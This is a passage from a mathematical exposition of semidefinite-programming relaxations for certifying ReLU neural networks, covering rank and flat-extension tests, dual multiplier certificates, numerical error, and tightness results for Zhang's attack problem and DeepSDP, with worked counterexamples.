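The test requires an optimal matrix, because every run of the network produces a feasible matrix of rank one, whether or not the run is optimal. It is enough to check that $X_{jj}=x_j^2$ for every input coordinate.

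A solution with rank above one does not settle whether the relaxation is exact, unless that solution is unique. The rank is also hard to determine in practice. Every matrix that an interior-point method computes has full rank, so the user has to judge which eigenvalues would converge to zero if the solver continued.

The output error can also be larger than a small eigenvalue suggests. If the vector feeding a neuron has a component of length $d$ perpendicular to $\mathbf e$, the earlier upper limit on relaxed outputs allows the relaxed neuron to exceed the real one by as much as $d/2$. The matrix contains $d^2$, so a diagonal entry that is too large by $10^{-8}$ allows an output error of $5\times10^{-5}$.

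### Splitting a matrix into runs

A high-rank matrix can still prove exactness if it splits into runs. Suppose that an optimal matrix satisfies

$$G=\sum_i t_i\,v_iv_i^\top ,$$

where each $v_i$ is a run and the positive weights $t_i$ add up to one. The margins of the runs average to the relaxed minimum, and none of them can be lower. So all of them equal it, the relaxation is exact, and every $v_i$ contains a worst-case input.

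To find a split, one can use the fact that each $v_i$ must be a combination of the columns of $G$. In example B, write $p$ and $q$ for the two hidden values. The combinations of the midpoint's columns that start with a 1 are

$$(1,\;s,\;\tfrac12(1+s),\;\tfrac12(1-s)),$$

where the entries stand for $1$, $x$, $p$ and $q$. The ReLU equation $p(p-x)=0$ becomes $\tfrac14(1+s)(1-s)=0$, so $s$ is $1$ or $-1$. These are the runs at $x=1$ and $x=-1$, and giving each a weight of one half reproduces the midpoint. The midpoint therefore proves that the relaxation is exact, although its extracted input is wrong.

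At higher rank, this search requires solving a system of quadratic equations in many unknowns, which can be as hard as the original problem. The relaxation may still be exact if no split exists, as the full-rank matrix in example A shows.

### Flat extension

Polynomial optimisation offers a systematic way to find such splits using the Lasserre hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly large SDPs. The relaxation of order $t$ has a moment matrix $M_t$ with one row and one column for every product of at most $t$ variables. Each entry represents the product of its row and column labels. For verification, $M_1$ is the lifted matrix and $M_0$ is the number 1. Every $M_t$ contains $M_{t-1}$ as a block, and the constraints added at order $t$ never loosen the bound.

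Curto and Fialkow called $M_t$ a flat extension of $M_{t-1}$ if the two matrices have the same rank. They proved that a positive semidefinite flat extension of rank $r$ is a weighted average of the moment matrices of $r$ points. Henrion and Lasserre used this result to test whether a relaxation is exact. If the constraints are quadratic, as they are for a ReLU network, and an optimal $M_t$ is a flat extension of $M_{t-1}$, then the points satisfy the constraints, the relaxation of order $t$ is exact, and every point is a global minimiser. For constraints of higher degree, the test compares the rank of $M_t$ with that of a block smaller than $M_{t-1}$.

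At order one, the test requires $M_1$ to have the same rank as the scalar $M_0=1$, so it is the rank-one test. At order two, it can also certify solutions of higher rank. For quadratic constraints, a rank of at most $t$ for $M_t$ is always enough. The ranks of $M_0,\dots,M_t$ start at 1 and never decrease, so if the last is at most $t$, two consecutive ranks must be equal.

In example B, $M_2$ has ten rows, for $1$, $x$, $p$, $q$ and their six products. At an optimum, the constraints force every column to be a combination of the columns for $1$ and $x$, so $M_2$ has the same rank as $M_1$ and passes the test. One can then read off the solutions by looking at what multiplication by $x$ does to these two columns. It turns $1$ into $x$, and it turns $x$ into $x^2$, which equals $1$ at the optimum. This operation has the matrix

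$$\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{bmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues, $1$ and $-1$, are the two worst-case inputs.

Henrion gives a larger example in slides on GloptiPoly, a program that automates this procedure. For a problem in three variables, the relaxations of orders one to four gave lower bounds of $-6$, $-5.6923$, $-4.0685$ and $-4$. At order four the program certified the bound and returned two minimisers, $(2,0,0)$ and $(0.5,0,3)$. The number of unknowns in the SDP grew from 9 at order one to 164 at order four.

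This growth rules out applying the method directly to image classifiers. For the 200-neuron MNIST classifier, the lifted matrix has 986 rows, and $M_2$ would have 486,591 rows.

A failed rank test is inconclusive because flat extension is a strong condition but not a necessary one, as *Certifying Convergence of Lasserre’s Hierarchy via Flat Truncation* (2011) notes. The paper proposes flat truncation, which checks for equal ranks among the smaller blocks of $M_t$, and its main result is that this condition can generically serve as a certificate. In *Detecting Optimality and Extracting Solutions in Polynomial Optimization with the Truncated GNS*, López Quijorna gives a certificate that covers more cases than the established rank condition. The method modifies the optimal matrix and checks whether entries that stand for the same product are still equal.

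ReLU networks often fall outside the generic case because a whole region of inputs can tie for the worst margin, while a flat matrix describes only finitely many points. In example A this region is $[-1,0]$, so the maximum rank of an optimal $M_t$ keeps growing with $t$. If a solver returns a matrix of maximum rank, the test fails at every order, even though the relaxation is already exact at order one.

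### Finding multipliers for a known input

One can also start from a candidate input, perhaps one found by an attack, and try to prove that no other input is worse. Let $v^\star$ be the run on that input. The proof needs multipliers for which $S$ is positive semidefinite and $Sv^\star=0$, with a zero multiplier on every inequality that is strict at $v^\star$. The right-hand side of the certificate is then zero at $v^\star$, so the bound equals the candidate's margin. This proves that the candidate is a worst-case input and that the relaxation is exact.

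For example B, the certificate is

$$\begin{aligned}1-p-q=\;&\tfrac12(1-x^2)+p(x-p)+q(-x-q)\\&+\tfrac12(1-p-q)^2+\tfrac12(x-p+q)^2 .\end{aligned}$$

Expanding the right-hand side confirms the identity. The term $1-x^2$ is nonnegative on $[-1,1]$, the next two terms are zero for the ReLUs, and the last two are squares. So $p+q\le1$, both for the network and for the relaxation. The two squares form the dual matrix

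$$S=\tfrac12\begin{bmatrix}1&0&-1&-1\\0&1&-1&1\\-1&-1&2&0\\-1&1&0&2\end{bmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $0$, $0$, $\tfrac32$ and $\tfrac32$. It annihilates the run at $x=1$, which is $(1,1,1,0)$, and the run at $x=-1$, which is $(1,-1,0,1)$. A single set of multipliers therefore certifies both worst-case inputs.

Local optimality alone does not determine these multipliers. At $x=1$, the inequalities $p\ge x$ and $q\ge0$ are equalities, so they may have nonzero multipliers $\mu$ and $\nu$. The condition $Sv^\star=0$ then requires a multiplier of $\tfrac12$ on the input bound, $1+\mu$ on the first ReLU equation and $1+\nu$ on the second. Any nonnegative $\mu$ and $\nu$ meet it. But $S$ is positive semidefinite only if

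$$\tfrac12\ge\tfrac14(1+\mu)+\tfrac14(1+\nu),$$

which forces $\mu=\nu=0$. With $\mu=1$ and $\nu=0$, for example, the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ is about $-0.37$ and the proof fails.

Every ReLU network has this freedom. At a real run with a nonzero input to each neuron, the ReLU equation and the inequality that holds with equality have proportional gradients, so one can increase both multipliers together without violating the local conditions.

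If no suitable multipliers exist and the dual problem attains its optimum, then $v^\star v^{\star\top}$ is not optimal for the relaxation. Either the candidate is not a worst-case input or the relaxation is loose. If another method has proved that the candidate is a worst-case input, then the relaxation is loose.

### A condition that can be checked by formula

Dvijotham and colleagues give explicit multipliers for a candidate and a condition under which they work. For one hidden layer, the problem is to maximise $c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$ over a box. Let $\varepsilon$ contain half the width of the box in each coordinate, and let $x^\star$ be a local maximum at which no neuron's input is exactly zero. Write $s=|Wx^\star+b|$ for the distances of the neurons' inputs from zero and $g$ for the gradient of the objective at $x^\star$. The condition is

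$$\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{|g|}{\varepsilon}\right)-W^\top\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\max(c,0)}{2s}\right)W\succeq0 ,$$

with divisions entry by entry. If it holds, $x^\star$ is a global maximum and the relaxation is exact. The proof puts the multiplier $|g|/(2\varepsilon)$ on the input bounds and $\max(c,0)/s$ on the ReLU equations, and the displayed condition ensures that the dual matrix is positive semidefinite.

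A steep objective and neurons far from switching make the condition easier to satisfy, while a large box makes it harder. Only neurons with positive weights in the objective make the condition harder to satisfy, because without them the objective is concave and every local maximum is global. Dvijotham and colleagues expect the condition to favour adversarially trained networks, citing evidence that such training makes networks closer to linear near the input. However, they report error rates from their experiments, not how often the condition holds.

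In example B at $x=1$, all the quantities have size 1 and the condition reads $1-\tfrac12-\tfrac12\ge0$, which holds with nothing to spare. For a single neuron on $[l,u]$ with candidate $x=u$, it reads

$$\frac{2}{u-l}\ge\frac1{2u},$$

or $l\ge-3u$. This is exactly the threshold that the earlier calculation gave for a zero gap.

Dvijotham and colleagues prove only that the condition is sufficient. For one hidden layer without bounds on the hidden neurons, a candidate of this kind has a certificate exactly when the condition holds, because the local conditions only leave room to increase the multipliers on the ReLU equations, which makes it harder for $S$ to be positive semidefinite. Bounds on the hidden neurons add multipliers, so a certificate may then exist even when the condition fails.

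For deeper networks, they prove a version with one matrix condition per layer. Adjustable parameters between 0 and 1 divide each hidden layer's multipliers between the conditions on either side of it. Their scalable algorithm avoids eigenvalue calculations by requiring diagonal dominance, meaning each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This requirement weakens the relaxation, and the corresponding exactness guarantee also requires the matrices in the conditions to be diagonally dominant.

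### Certifying a low-rank solution

A solver for the low-rank factorisation may stop at a local minimum whose value is above the relaxed minimum, and possibly above the exact one, so its answer cannot be used as a bound without an optimality certificate. Chiu and Zhang therefore discard the solver's objective value and compute a bound from its multipliers.

Their Proposition 3.1 gives a valid bound even if the dual matrix has negative eigenvalues. Let $\lambda_{\min}(S)$ be its smallest eigenvalue, and let $R^2$ be an upper limit on the trace of the lifted matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. Then

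$$\text{exact minimum}\;\ge\;\beta+R^2\min\{0,\lambda_{\min}(S)\}.$$

The bound follows from the certificate identity, in which the constraint terms are still nonnegative and $v^\top Sv$ is at least $\lambda_{\min}(S)\|v\|^2$. For a run, $\|v\|^2$ is the trace of $vv^\top$, so it is at most $R^2$. The bound holds for any multipliers with the right signs, including those from a solver that stopped early.

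Bad multipliers still give a weak bound. In example B, every run satisfies $\|v\|^2=1+2x^2\le3$, so the multipliers whose matrix has smallest eigenvalue $-0.37$ give $p+q\le2.10$, while the correct ones give $p+q\le1$.

Theorem 3.2 of Chiu and Zhang gives a condition under which some multipliers close the remaining difference. Let $r^\star$ be the maximum rank of an optimal matrix of the convex relaxation. If the rank is capped at $r^\star$, some multipliers give a bound equal to the minimum of the capped problem, because the cap excludes no optimal matrix and every capped problem has the same dual. The theorem relies on strong duality and on the existence of optimal multipliers, which can fail in a deep network without strict feasibility. The capped minimum can still be lower than the exact minimum, so the theorem concerns optimality for the relaxation, not exactness.

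The solver must then find those multipliers. A nonlinear solver returns multipliers that satisfy the local optimality conditions at its solution. Chiu and Zhang prove that these multipliers are unique if, for every neuron, the vector of its input before the ReLU has nonzero components both along and perpendicular to $\mathbf e$. If the solution is globally optimal for the relaxation, the optimal multipliers also satisfy the local conditions, so they must be the ones the solver returned. One eigenvalue calculation with the returned multipliers therefore determines whether the solution is globally optimal.

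Under the same condition, a negative eigenvalue proves that the solution is not optimal, and the corresponding eigenvector gives a direction that improves the solution. The algorithm adds a column to the thin matrix and moves a distance $t$ along the eigenvector. To leading order, this lowers the objective by an amount proportional to $t^2|\lambda_{\min}(S)|$. The solver restarts from there, and the procedure repeats until the eigenvalue is close enough to zero. Chiu and Zhang report that at most ten columns were enough to reduce the duality gap to $10^{-8}$. This gap is the difference between the low-rank value and the dual bound, not the relaxation gap. Guaranteeing a zero duality gap can require on the order of $\sqrt n$ columns, where $n$ is the number of inputs and neurons.

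The uniqueness condition fails at every rank-one solution, because all the perpendicular parts are zero there. The guarantee therefore does not cover the solutions that prove exactness most directly. Example B has this problem at $x=1$, where the local conditions allow a two-parameter family of multipliers, only one of which gives a certificate.

### Searching for multipliers that are not unique

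Zhang and colleagues face the same difficulty with the doubly nonnegative relaxation, even at solutions of higher rank. Many entries of its optimal matrix are zero, so many of the nonnegativity constraints hold with equality and their gradients are linearly dependent. The solver returns one of many possible sets of multipliers. If that set gives an $S$ with a negative eigenvalue, another set might still give a valid certificate.

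Their remedy is to search the whole family. Let $Y$ be the thin matrix from the solver, so that the lifted matrix is $YY^\top$. They solve

$$\max_y\;\lambda_{\min}(S(y))\quad\text{subject to}\quad S(y)\,Y=0,$$

together with the sign conditions on the multipliers and the requirement that constraints with slack have zero multipliers. This problem is convex, because $S$ depends linearly on $y$ and the smallest eigenvalue is a concave function of a symmetric matrix. It becomes an SDP if one maximises a number $\theta$ subject to $S(y)-\theta I\succeq0$. For the run at $x=1$ in example B, the search would set $\mu=\nu=0$ and recover the certificate.

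If the maximum is nonnegative, $YY^\top$ is optimal for the relaxation. If it is negative and the relaxation satisfies a suitable regularity condition, such as strict feasibility, no certificate exists and $YY^\top$ is not optimal. Zhang and colleagues state this condition but do not prove that their relaxation satisfies it, and without it a negative maximum is inconclusive.

The search takes a lot of computation because it requires solving an SDP of the same dimension as the relaxation that the low-rank method was meant to avoid. The paper uses an interior-point method only to show that certificates exist, and notes that the search can stop as soon as it finds any positive semidefinite $S$. It leaves a scalable version to future work.

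In 0.075 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' queries, the low-rank value matched that of the exact mixed-integer solver, but the search did not produce a certificate. They attribute the missing certificate to the interior-point solver running out of time. However, matching values do not by themselves prove that the relaxation is exact. The matrix of a worst-case run always has the exact value, and a low-rank solver could stop there even if the relaxation has a better solution, which only a dual bound can rule out.

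### Numerical error

Computed multipliers almost never give a dual matrix $S$ that is exactly positive semidefinite. If $Sv^\star=0$ or $SY=0$, then $S$ has a zero eigenvalue, so it can be positive semidefinite only if its smallest eigenvalue is exactly zero, and rounding can move that eigenvalue above or below zero.

If $S$ has a slightly negative eigenvalue, Proposition 3.1 of Chiu and Zhang still gives a valid bound, though a slightly lower one. Their algorithm replaces any negative inequality multiplier by zero, computes $S$, and subtracts $R^2$ times the size of the negative eigenvalue from the bound. $R^2$ can be large. For the 200-neuron MNIST classifier with pixels between 0 and 1, if no neuron's output exceeds 10, then $R^2=1+784+20{,}000=20{,}785$, and an eigenvalue of $-10^{-8}$ lowers the bound by about 0.0002. A strict proof must also allow for rounding in $\beta$ and in the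 computed eigenvalue, for instance by using interval arithmetic.

Zhang and colleagues instead account for rounding by allowing small violations of the equations in their search, because those equations may have no exact solution in finite precision. They set the limits on these violations from the errors in the solver's own multipliers. A successful search then proves that the matrix is optimal up to an error that depends on those limits.

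The exact minimum lies between any valid lower bound and the margin of any real input. If the two differ by $10^{-4}$, the relaxation gap is at most $10^{-4}$ but need not be zero. For example, for the single neuron on $[l,u]$ with $u=1$ and $l=-3.01$, the exact maximum is 1 and the relaxed maximum is about 1.000006. A gap test with tolerance $10^{-4}$ would classify the relaxation as exact there, and for $l$ down to about $-3.04$, although the true threshold is $l=-3$. The optimal matrix at $l=-3.01$ has $x\approx0.995$ and $X-x^2\approx0.02$, so a rank test with the same tolerance would classify the relaxation as inexact.

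A proof of equality needs exact arithmetic. In example B, a solver might return multipliers such as 0.4999999 and 1.0000002, which one can round to $\tfrac12$ and 1 and check by expanding the identity. This is harder in general, because the optimal multipliers may be irrational. Rounding them to nearby fractions changes $S$, and even a tiny change can make a zero eigenvalue of $S$ negative.

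## Networks for which tightness has been proved or refuted

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time relaxation is exact for every network, so any proof of tightness needs special assumptions. The theorems below that prove tightness concern a single neuron or a single hidden layer. Zhang proves unique rank-one tightness for a variant of the attack problem. Azuma et al. and Chiu et al. prove value tightness for bounds on a network's output, although two of the theorems by Azuma et al. are false as stated. The numerical cases and the counterexample are hand calculations.

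### Zhang's least-squares problem

The usual attack problem looks for the smallest change to an image $\hat x$ that makes a wrong class overtake the right one. The outputs of the last hidden layer must then lie in a half-space. Zhang replaces the half-space by a ball with centre $\hat z$ and radius $\rho$:

$$\min_x\;\|x-\hat x\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|f(x)-\hat z\|\le\rho ,$$

where $f(x)$ lists the outputs of the last hidden layer. He makes this change because the relaxation of the usual problem is often loose, while the relaxation of the new one is often tight for a finite radius.

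If the ball lies inside the half-space and touches its boundary, every solution is a real adversarial example. The optimal distance is then an upper bound on the distance in the usual problem, and it converges to that distance as the ball grows to fill the half-space. A tight relaxation of the ball problem therefore gives a good attack, but it doesn't prove that no smaller attack exists.

### One neuron

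For one neuron, the problem is to minimise $|x-\hat x|$ subject to $|\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\hat z|\le\rho$. In vector form, the relaxation minimises the distance from $\mathbf x$ to $\hat x\,\mathbf e$, subject to the spherical cap of possible outputs for $\mathbf x$ coming within $\rho$ of the target $\hat z\,\mathbf e$.

Zhang solves this as two projections. The inner one projects the target onto the cap. When the target is above the cap, the nearest point lies on the line from the target to the centre of the ball, $\mathbf x/2$, so the distance is $\|\hat z\mathbf e-\mathbf x/2\|-\|\mathbf x/2\|$. Requiring this to be at most $\rho$ and multiplying by two gives

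$$\|\mathbf x-2\hat z\,\mathbf e\|-\|\mathbf x\|\le2\rho .$$

A hyperboloid is a surface on which the distances to two fixed points differ by a constant. Here the fixed points are the origin and $2\hat z\,\mathbf e$, and the allowed vectors $\mathbf x$ lie on one side of the surface, below a plane at height $\hat z+\rho$. The outer projection takes $\hat x\,\mathbf e$ to the nearest allowed vector. The relaxation is tight exactly when that vector is unique and lies on the hyperboloid's major axis, the line through $\mathbf e$.

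Suppose that $\hat z>\rho>0$ and that $\hat x$ is too small to be allowed. The surface then forms a dome over the starting point, with its top at $(\hat z-\rho)\mathbf e$, the correct answer. From just below the top, the top is the nearest point of the dome. From far below, the sides are nearer, and the projection leaves the axis. Zhang finds where this change happens with the S-lemma, a theorem which implies that a problem with a quadratic objective and one quadratic constraint has the same optimal value as its dual, even if it is nonconvex. One can also compare the distance to the top with the dome's radius of curvature there, which is $(\hat z^2-\rho^2)/\rho$. Both methods put the change at

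$$\hat z-\hat x=\frac{\hat z^2}{\rho}.$$

Theorem 2.1 combines this with the simpler cases. The relaxation is tight if and only if

$$\rho\ge|\hat z|\qquad\text{or}\qquad\rho<\frac{\hat z}{1-\min\{0,\hat x/\hat z\}} .$$

When $\rho\ge|\hat z|$, the hyperboloid disappears, leaving a half-space whose nearest point is always on the axis. When $\hat x\ge0$ and $\hat z>0$, the second condition reduces to $\rho<\hat z$, so the two conditions cover every radius. This relaxation can therefore be loose only for a neuron that is initially inactive.

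Take $\hat z=1$ and $\hat x=-1$. According to the theorem, the relaxation is loose for $\tfrac12\le\rho<1$. At $\rho=0.8$ the neuron must output at least 0.2, so the nearest valid input is $x=0.2$, at a distance of 1.2. In the loose range, the relaxed distance is

$$\sqrt{(\hat z^2-\rho^2)\left(\left(1-\frac{\hat x}{\hat z}\right)^2-1\right)},$$

which here equals $\sqrt{1.08}\approx1.04$. The optimal matrix has $x=-0.28$ and $X=0.64$. On the extracted input, $-0.28$, the real neuron outputs 0, which is outside the permitted ball.

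The theorem's strict inequality can be weakened to include equality. At $\rho=\tfrac12$ the relaxed problem still has the top of the dome as its only solution, with the correct distance of 1.5. The constraint forces the perpendicular part of $\mathbf x$ to be zero there, although Zhang concludes in his proof that this part is not unique because the multiplier reaches its upper limit. Beyond the threshold, the relaxed distance is strictly smaller than the exact one, so for this problem the optimal values are equal exactly when the relaxation has a unique rank-one solution.

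The theorem also settles the usual attack on one neuron, in which the output must reach some level $c>0$. Setting $\hat z=c+\rho$ turns the threshold into

$$\hat x\ge-c-\frac{c^2}\rho .$$

As $\rho$ grows, the last term vanishes and the condition becomes $\hat x\ge-c$. A finite ball therefore allows starting points further below zero, which is consistent with Zhang's reason for studying finite balls.

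### One hidden layer

For a layer $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, Zhang gives conditions that are sufficient but not necessary. Let $\hat z_{\min}$ be the smallest entry of the target, and let

$$\kappa=\|W\|^2\,\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\|_\infty ,$$

where $\|W\|$ is the largest singular value and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute row sum of a matrix, or the largest absolute entry of a vector. According to Theorem 2.2, the relaxation is tight if $\rho\ge\|\mathrm{ReLU}(W\hat x)-\hat z\|$, which is the trivial case in which the original image already satisfies the constraint. It is also tight if

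$$\rho<\frac{\hat z_{\min}}{2(1+\kappa)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|W\hat x-\hat z\|_\infty<\frac{\hat z_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa}.$$

The proof divides the permitted squared error $\rho^2$ among the neurons. Each neuron contributes a hyperboloid, and the proof projects the input vectors jointly onto the region that all the hyperboloids allow. The S-lemma is no longer exact with several constraints, so Zhang uses a weaker version that gives a sufficient condition. Moving the input vectors off the line through $\mathbf e$ loosens the neurons' constraints but adds squared length to the objective. The constraints' multipliers measure how much the loosening can reduce the objective. Under the conditions above, this reduction is always smaller than the added squared length, however the error is divided, so every optimal list of vectors lies on the line. The collinearity criterion then implies that the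 solution is unique and has rank one.

The theorem's condition is stricter than necessary even for one neuron. With $W=1$, $\hat x=-1$ and $\hat z=1$, it requires $\rho<\tfrac14$, while the true threshold is $\tfrac12$.

Zhang's assumptions, which he calls mild in the abstract, exclude many ordinary layers. Since $\kappa$ is at least 1, every entry of the target must exceed $4\rho$, so every neuron must be on at the target. The matrix $WW^\top$ must also be invertible, which is impossible if the layer has more neurons than inputs. This rules out the first layers of the networks on which he tests the theory, so the theory cannot explain any tightness he observed there. The fully connected networks have 50 neurons in that layer and 49 input pixels, and the convolutional one has at least 2,704 neurons and 784 pixels.

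The nontrivial condition cannot cover the usual attack problem either. If a ball touches the boundary of the half-space, the distance from its centre to the origin is at most $\rho$ plus a constant, so no entry of $\hat z$ can exceed $4\rho$ once $\rho$ is large.

### Why a second layer usually breaks tightness

For networks with several layers, Zhang proves tightness only in the trivial case where $\hat x$ already satisfies the constraint and the optimal distance is zero. He uses the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ to explain the difficulty. It computes the same function as a single ReLU, so the exact problem is the same, but the relaxation is different.

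Suppose again that $\hat x<0$ and $\hat z>\rho>0$. Let the first neuron's output vector $\mathbf z$ have length $r$ and make an angle $\theta$ with $\mathbf e$. The nearest input vector that can produce $\mathbf z$ is at a distance of

$$r+|\hat x|\cos\theta$$

from $\hat x\,\mathbf e$. Tilting $\mathbf z$ away from $\mathbf e$ reduces $\cos\theta$, so the relaxation gains by tilting unless this makes $\mathbf z$ much longer.

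In the one-layer network, $\mathbf z$ must lie in the ball of radius $\rho$ around $\hat z\,\mathbf e$. The surface of this ball curves away from the origin, so tilted vectors have to be longer. In the two-layer network, the ball constrains only the output of the second neuron, whose input is $\mathbf z$, so $\mathbf z$ must satisfy the hyperboloid condition instead. The hyperboloid curves the other way. As Zhang points out, a vector on it can be tilted and still be almost as short as the shortest one.

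He leaves the detailed computation out, but it is short. The hyperboloid condition becomes $r\ge(\hat z^2-\rho^2)/(\rho+\hat z\cos\theta)$, so the relaxed problem is to minimise

$$\frac{\hat z^2-\rho^2}{\rho+\hat z\cos\theta}+|\hat x|\cos\theta ,\qquad 0\le\cos\theta\le1 .$$

This function is strictly convex in $\cos\theta$. Its minimum is at $\cos\theta=1$, where $\mathbf z$ lies along $\mathbf e$, exactly when the slope there is not positive. The two networks therefore have these conditions for tightness:

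$$\text{one layer: }\;|\hat x|\le\frac{\hat z(\hat z-\rho)}{\rho},\qquad\text{two layers: }\;|\hat x|\le\frac{\hat z(\hat z-\rho)}{\hat z+\rho}.$$

For $\hat z=1$ and $\hat x=-1$, the two-layer condition fails for every radius between 0 and 1.

| Radius $\rho$ | Exact distance | One-layer relaxation | Two-layer relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.76 |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.43 |
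| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.23 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact distance jumps from about 1 to 0 at $\rho=1$, because an output of 0 then becomes acceptable and the input need not change. Both relaxed distances fall to zero continuously, so the gap between them and the exact distance is large just before the jump.

The two-layer relaxation can be tight even when the optimal distance is positive. For example, with $\hat z=1$ and $\rho=\tfrac12$, it is tight for starting points from $-\tfrac13$ to 0. For the usual attack, where the output must reach $c$, the one-layer relaxation is tight down to $\hat x=-c$ and the two-layer relaxation down to $\hat x=-c/2$.

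Zhang's conclusion that deep relaxations are usually loose is based on this example and his experiments, not on a theorem about deep networks. His relaxation has no bounds on the hidden neurons. In the earlier two-layer example with objective $z-\delta w$, adding such a bound reduced the gap from 0.05 to about 0.0007, so depth alone doesn't determine the size of the gap.

### DeepSDP

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas introduced DeepSDP in 2019 as a way of enclosing all the outputs that a network can produce on a given input set. It searches for three matrices $P$, $Q$ and $S$ such that

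$$M_{\mathrm{in}}(P)+M_{\mathrm{mid}}(Q)+M_{\mathrm{out}}(S)\succeq0 .$$

Each $M$ rewrites a quadratic expression in terms of the same list of variables. The expression for $P$ is never positive on the input set, and the expression for $Q$ is never positive when the neurons obey the ReLU equations. Since the sum of all three expressions is never negative, the expression for $S$ cannot be negative for any input in that set. If that expression is $d-c^\top f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is now the network's final output, this proves $c^\top f(x)\le d$. DeepSDP searches for the smallest $d$ that can be proved this way.

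This is a dual certificate of the kind described earlier. Azuma and colleagues write out the matrix relaxation of which DeepSDP is the dual. It contains the canonical ReLU constraints and, for every pair of neurons with inputs $w_i,w_j$ and outputs $z_i,z_j$, the extra constraint

$$(z_j-z_i)\big((z_j-z_i)-(w_j-w_i)\big)\le0 .$$

The constraint is valid because the ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, so the difference between two outputs lies between 0 and the difference between the inputs. Azuma and colleagues do not use these pairwise constraints in their tightness proofs. If the relaxation is exact in value without them, it remains exact with them, because valid constraints can only move the relaxed value towards the exact one.

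Zhang's distance objective penalises the perpendicular parts of input vectors, but DeepSDP optimises the output, so its objective does not penalise them. Azuma and colleagues therefore aim to prove only that some rank-one solution exists.

### A single neuron in DeepSDP

Let the input set be an interval with centre $\hat x$ and radius $r$, and let the neuron compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b)$. Azuma and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.5 that the relaxation has a rank-one solution if $\hat x+b\ge0$. They first choose the best output vector for a given input vector, then choose the best input vector, and show that some optimal choice lies along $\mathbf e$.

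When $b=0$, the vector picture gives a short argument for the largest output. The input vector must satisfy $\|\mathbf x-\hat x\,\mathbf e\|\le r$, and the relaxed output is at most half the sum of the input vector's coordinate along $\mathbf e$ and its length. If $\hat x\ge0$, the point $(\hat x+r)\mathbf e$ maximises both quantities, so the relaxation is exact. If $\hat x<0$, the longest vector points opposite to $\mathbf e$, so no single point maximises both.

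The conflict does not immediately open a gap, since the earlier threshold $l\ge-3u$, written in terms of centre and radius, is $\hat x\ge-r/2$.

Theorem 4.5 applies only to bounds on the neuron's output. The margin $t+\tfrac34x-z$ also involves the input, and on $[-1,3]$ the relaxation has a gap of $\tfrac18$ for this margin, even though the centre is 1 and the condition therefore holds.

### Box inputs and diagonal weights

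In Theorem 5.8, Azuma and colleagues consider a layer whose inputs lie in a box and assume that the weight matrix is diagonal. Each neuron then has its own input, so a linear objective splits into separate one-neuron problems, and Theorem 4.5 applies to each.

As worded, the theorem states that any solution of the relaxation has the collinear form that gives rank one. Example A, which minimises $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ over $[-1,1]$, is a counterexample. It is a one-by-one diagonal case centred at zero, and many of its optimal matrices have rank two or three. The one-neuron argument supports the conclusion with "some solution" in place of "any solution".

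The statement also omits the condition $\hat x\ge-b$ in each coordinate, which the proof uses. Without it, even value tightness can fail. In example C, which maximises $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ over $[-3,0.5]$, the relaxation's optimal value exceeds the true maximum by 0.1125.

The single-neuron formula gives the exact gap for a diagonal layer. Suppose we maximise $\sum_i c_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_ix_i+b_i)$ and the input to neuron $i$ ranges from $l_i<0$ to $u_i>0$. The one-neuron solutions fit together in a single lifted matrix if each neuron's vectors have their own perpendicular direction, so the gaps add up:

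$$\text{gap}=\sum_{i:\;c_i>0,\;l_i<-3u_i}c_i\,\frac{(l_i+3u_i)^2}{8\,|l_i+u_i|}.$$

Ten copies of example C, for instance, have a total gap of 1.125.

Almost no trained network has diagonal weights, but this assumption cannot be dropped. The earlier network with neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ has zero biases and a box centred at zero, yet its relaxed maximum is $1+\sqrt2$ and its exact maximum is 2.

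### Ball inputs

For Euclidean balls, Azuma and colleagues claim in Theorem 5.6 (April 2025 version) that DeepSDP is tight for every network with one hidden layer. This is false without a condition on the ball's centre, because example C has a gap and its input set is an interval, which is a one-dimensional ball. A condition on the centre would still not be enough, as the next example shows. Its ball is centred at zero and its network has no biases, so every neuron satisfies the condition of Theorem 4.5.

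Take three unit vectors in the plane at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°:

$$a_1=(1,0),\qquad a_2=\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2\right),\qquad a_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2\right).$$

The problem is to maximise $|a_1^\top x|+|a_2^\top x|+|a_3^\top x|$ over the unit disc. Since $|t|=\mathrm{ReLU}(t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$, a network with one hidden layer of six ReLUs computes this sum.

Each absolute value $|a_i^\top x|$ is the larger of $s_ia_i^\top x$ over the signs $s_i=\pm1$, so the exact maximum is the largest value of $\sum_i s_ia_i^\top x$ over all signs and all $x$ in the disc. For fixed signs, the maximum over the disc is the length of $s_1a_1+s_2a_2+s_3a_3$. Up to an overall change of sign, there are four sign combinations. Three give a vector of length 2 and one gives the zero vector. The exact maximum is therefore 2, and $x=a_1$ attains it, since the three absolute values there are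 $1$, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$.

In the relaxation, let $\mathbf p_i$ be the vector that stands for $a_i^\top x$. The two neurons that compute $|a_i^\top x|$ have relaxed outputs that add up to at most $\|\mathbf p_i\|$, as in example B. The squared lengths satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^3\|\mathbf p_i\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^3a_i^\top Xa_i=\tfrac32(X_{11}+X_{22})\le\tfrac32 ,$$

because $a_1a_1^\top+a_2a_2^\top+a_3a_3^\top=\tfrac32I$ and the disc constraint is $X_{11}+X_{22}\le1$. Three lengths whose squares add up to at most $\tfrac32$ have a sum of at most $\sqrt{3\cdot\tfrac32}$. So the relaxed maximum is at most

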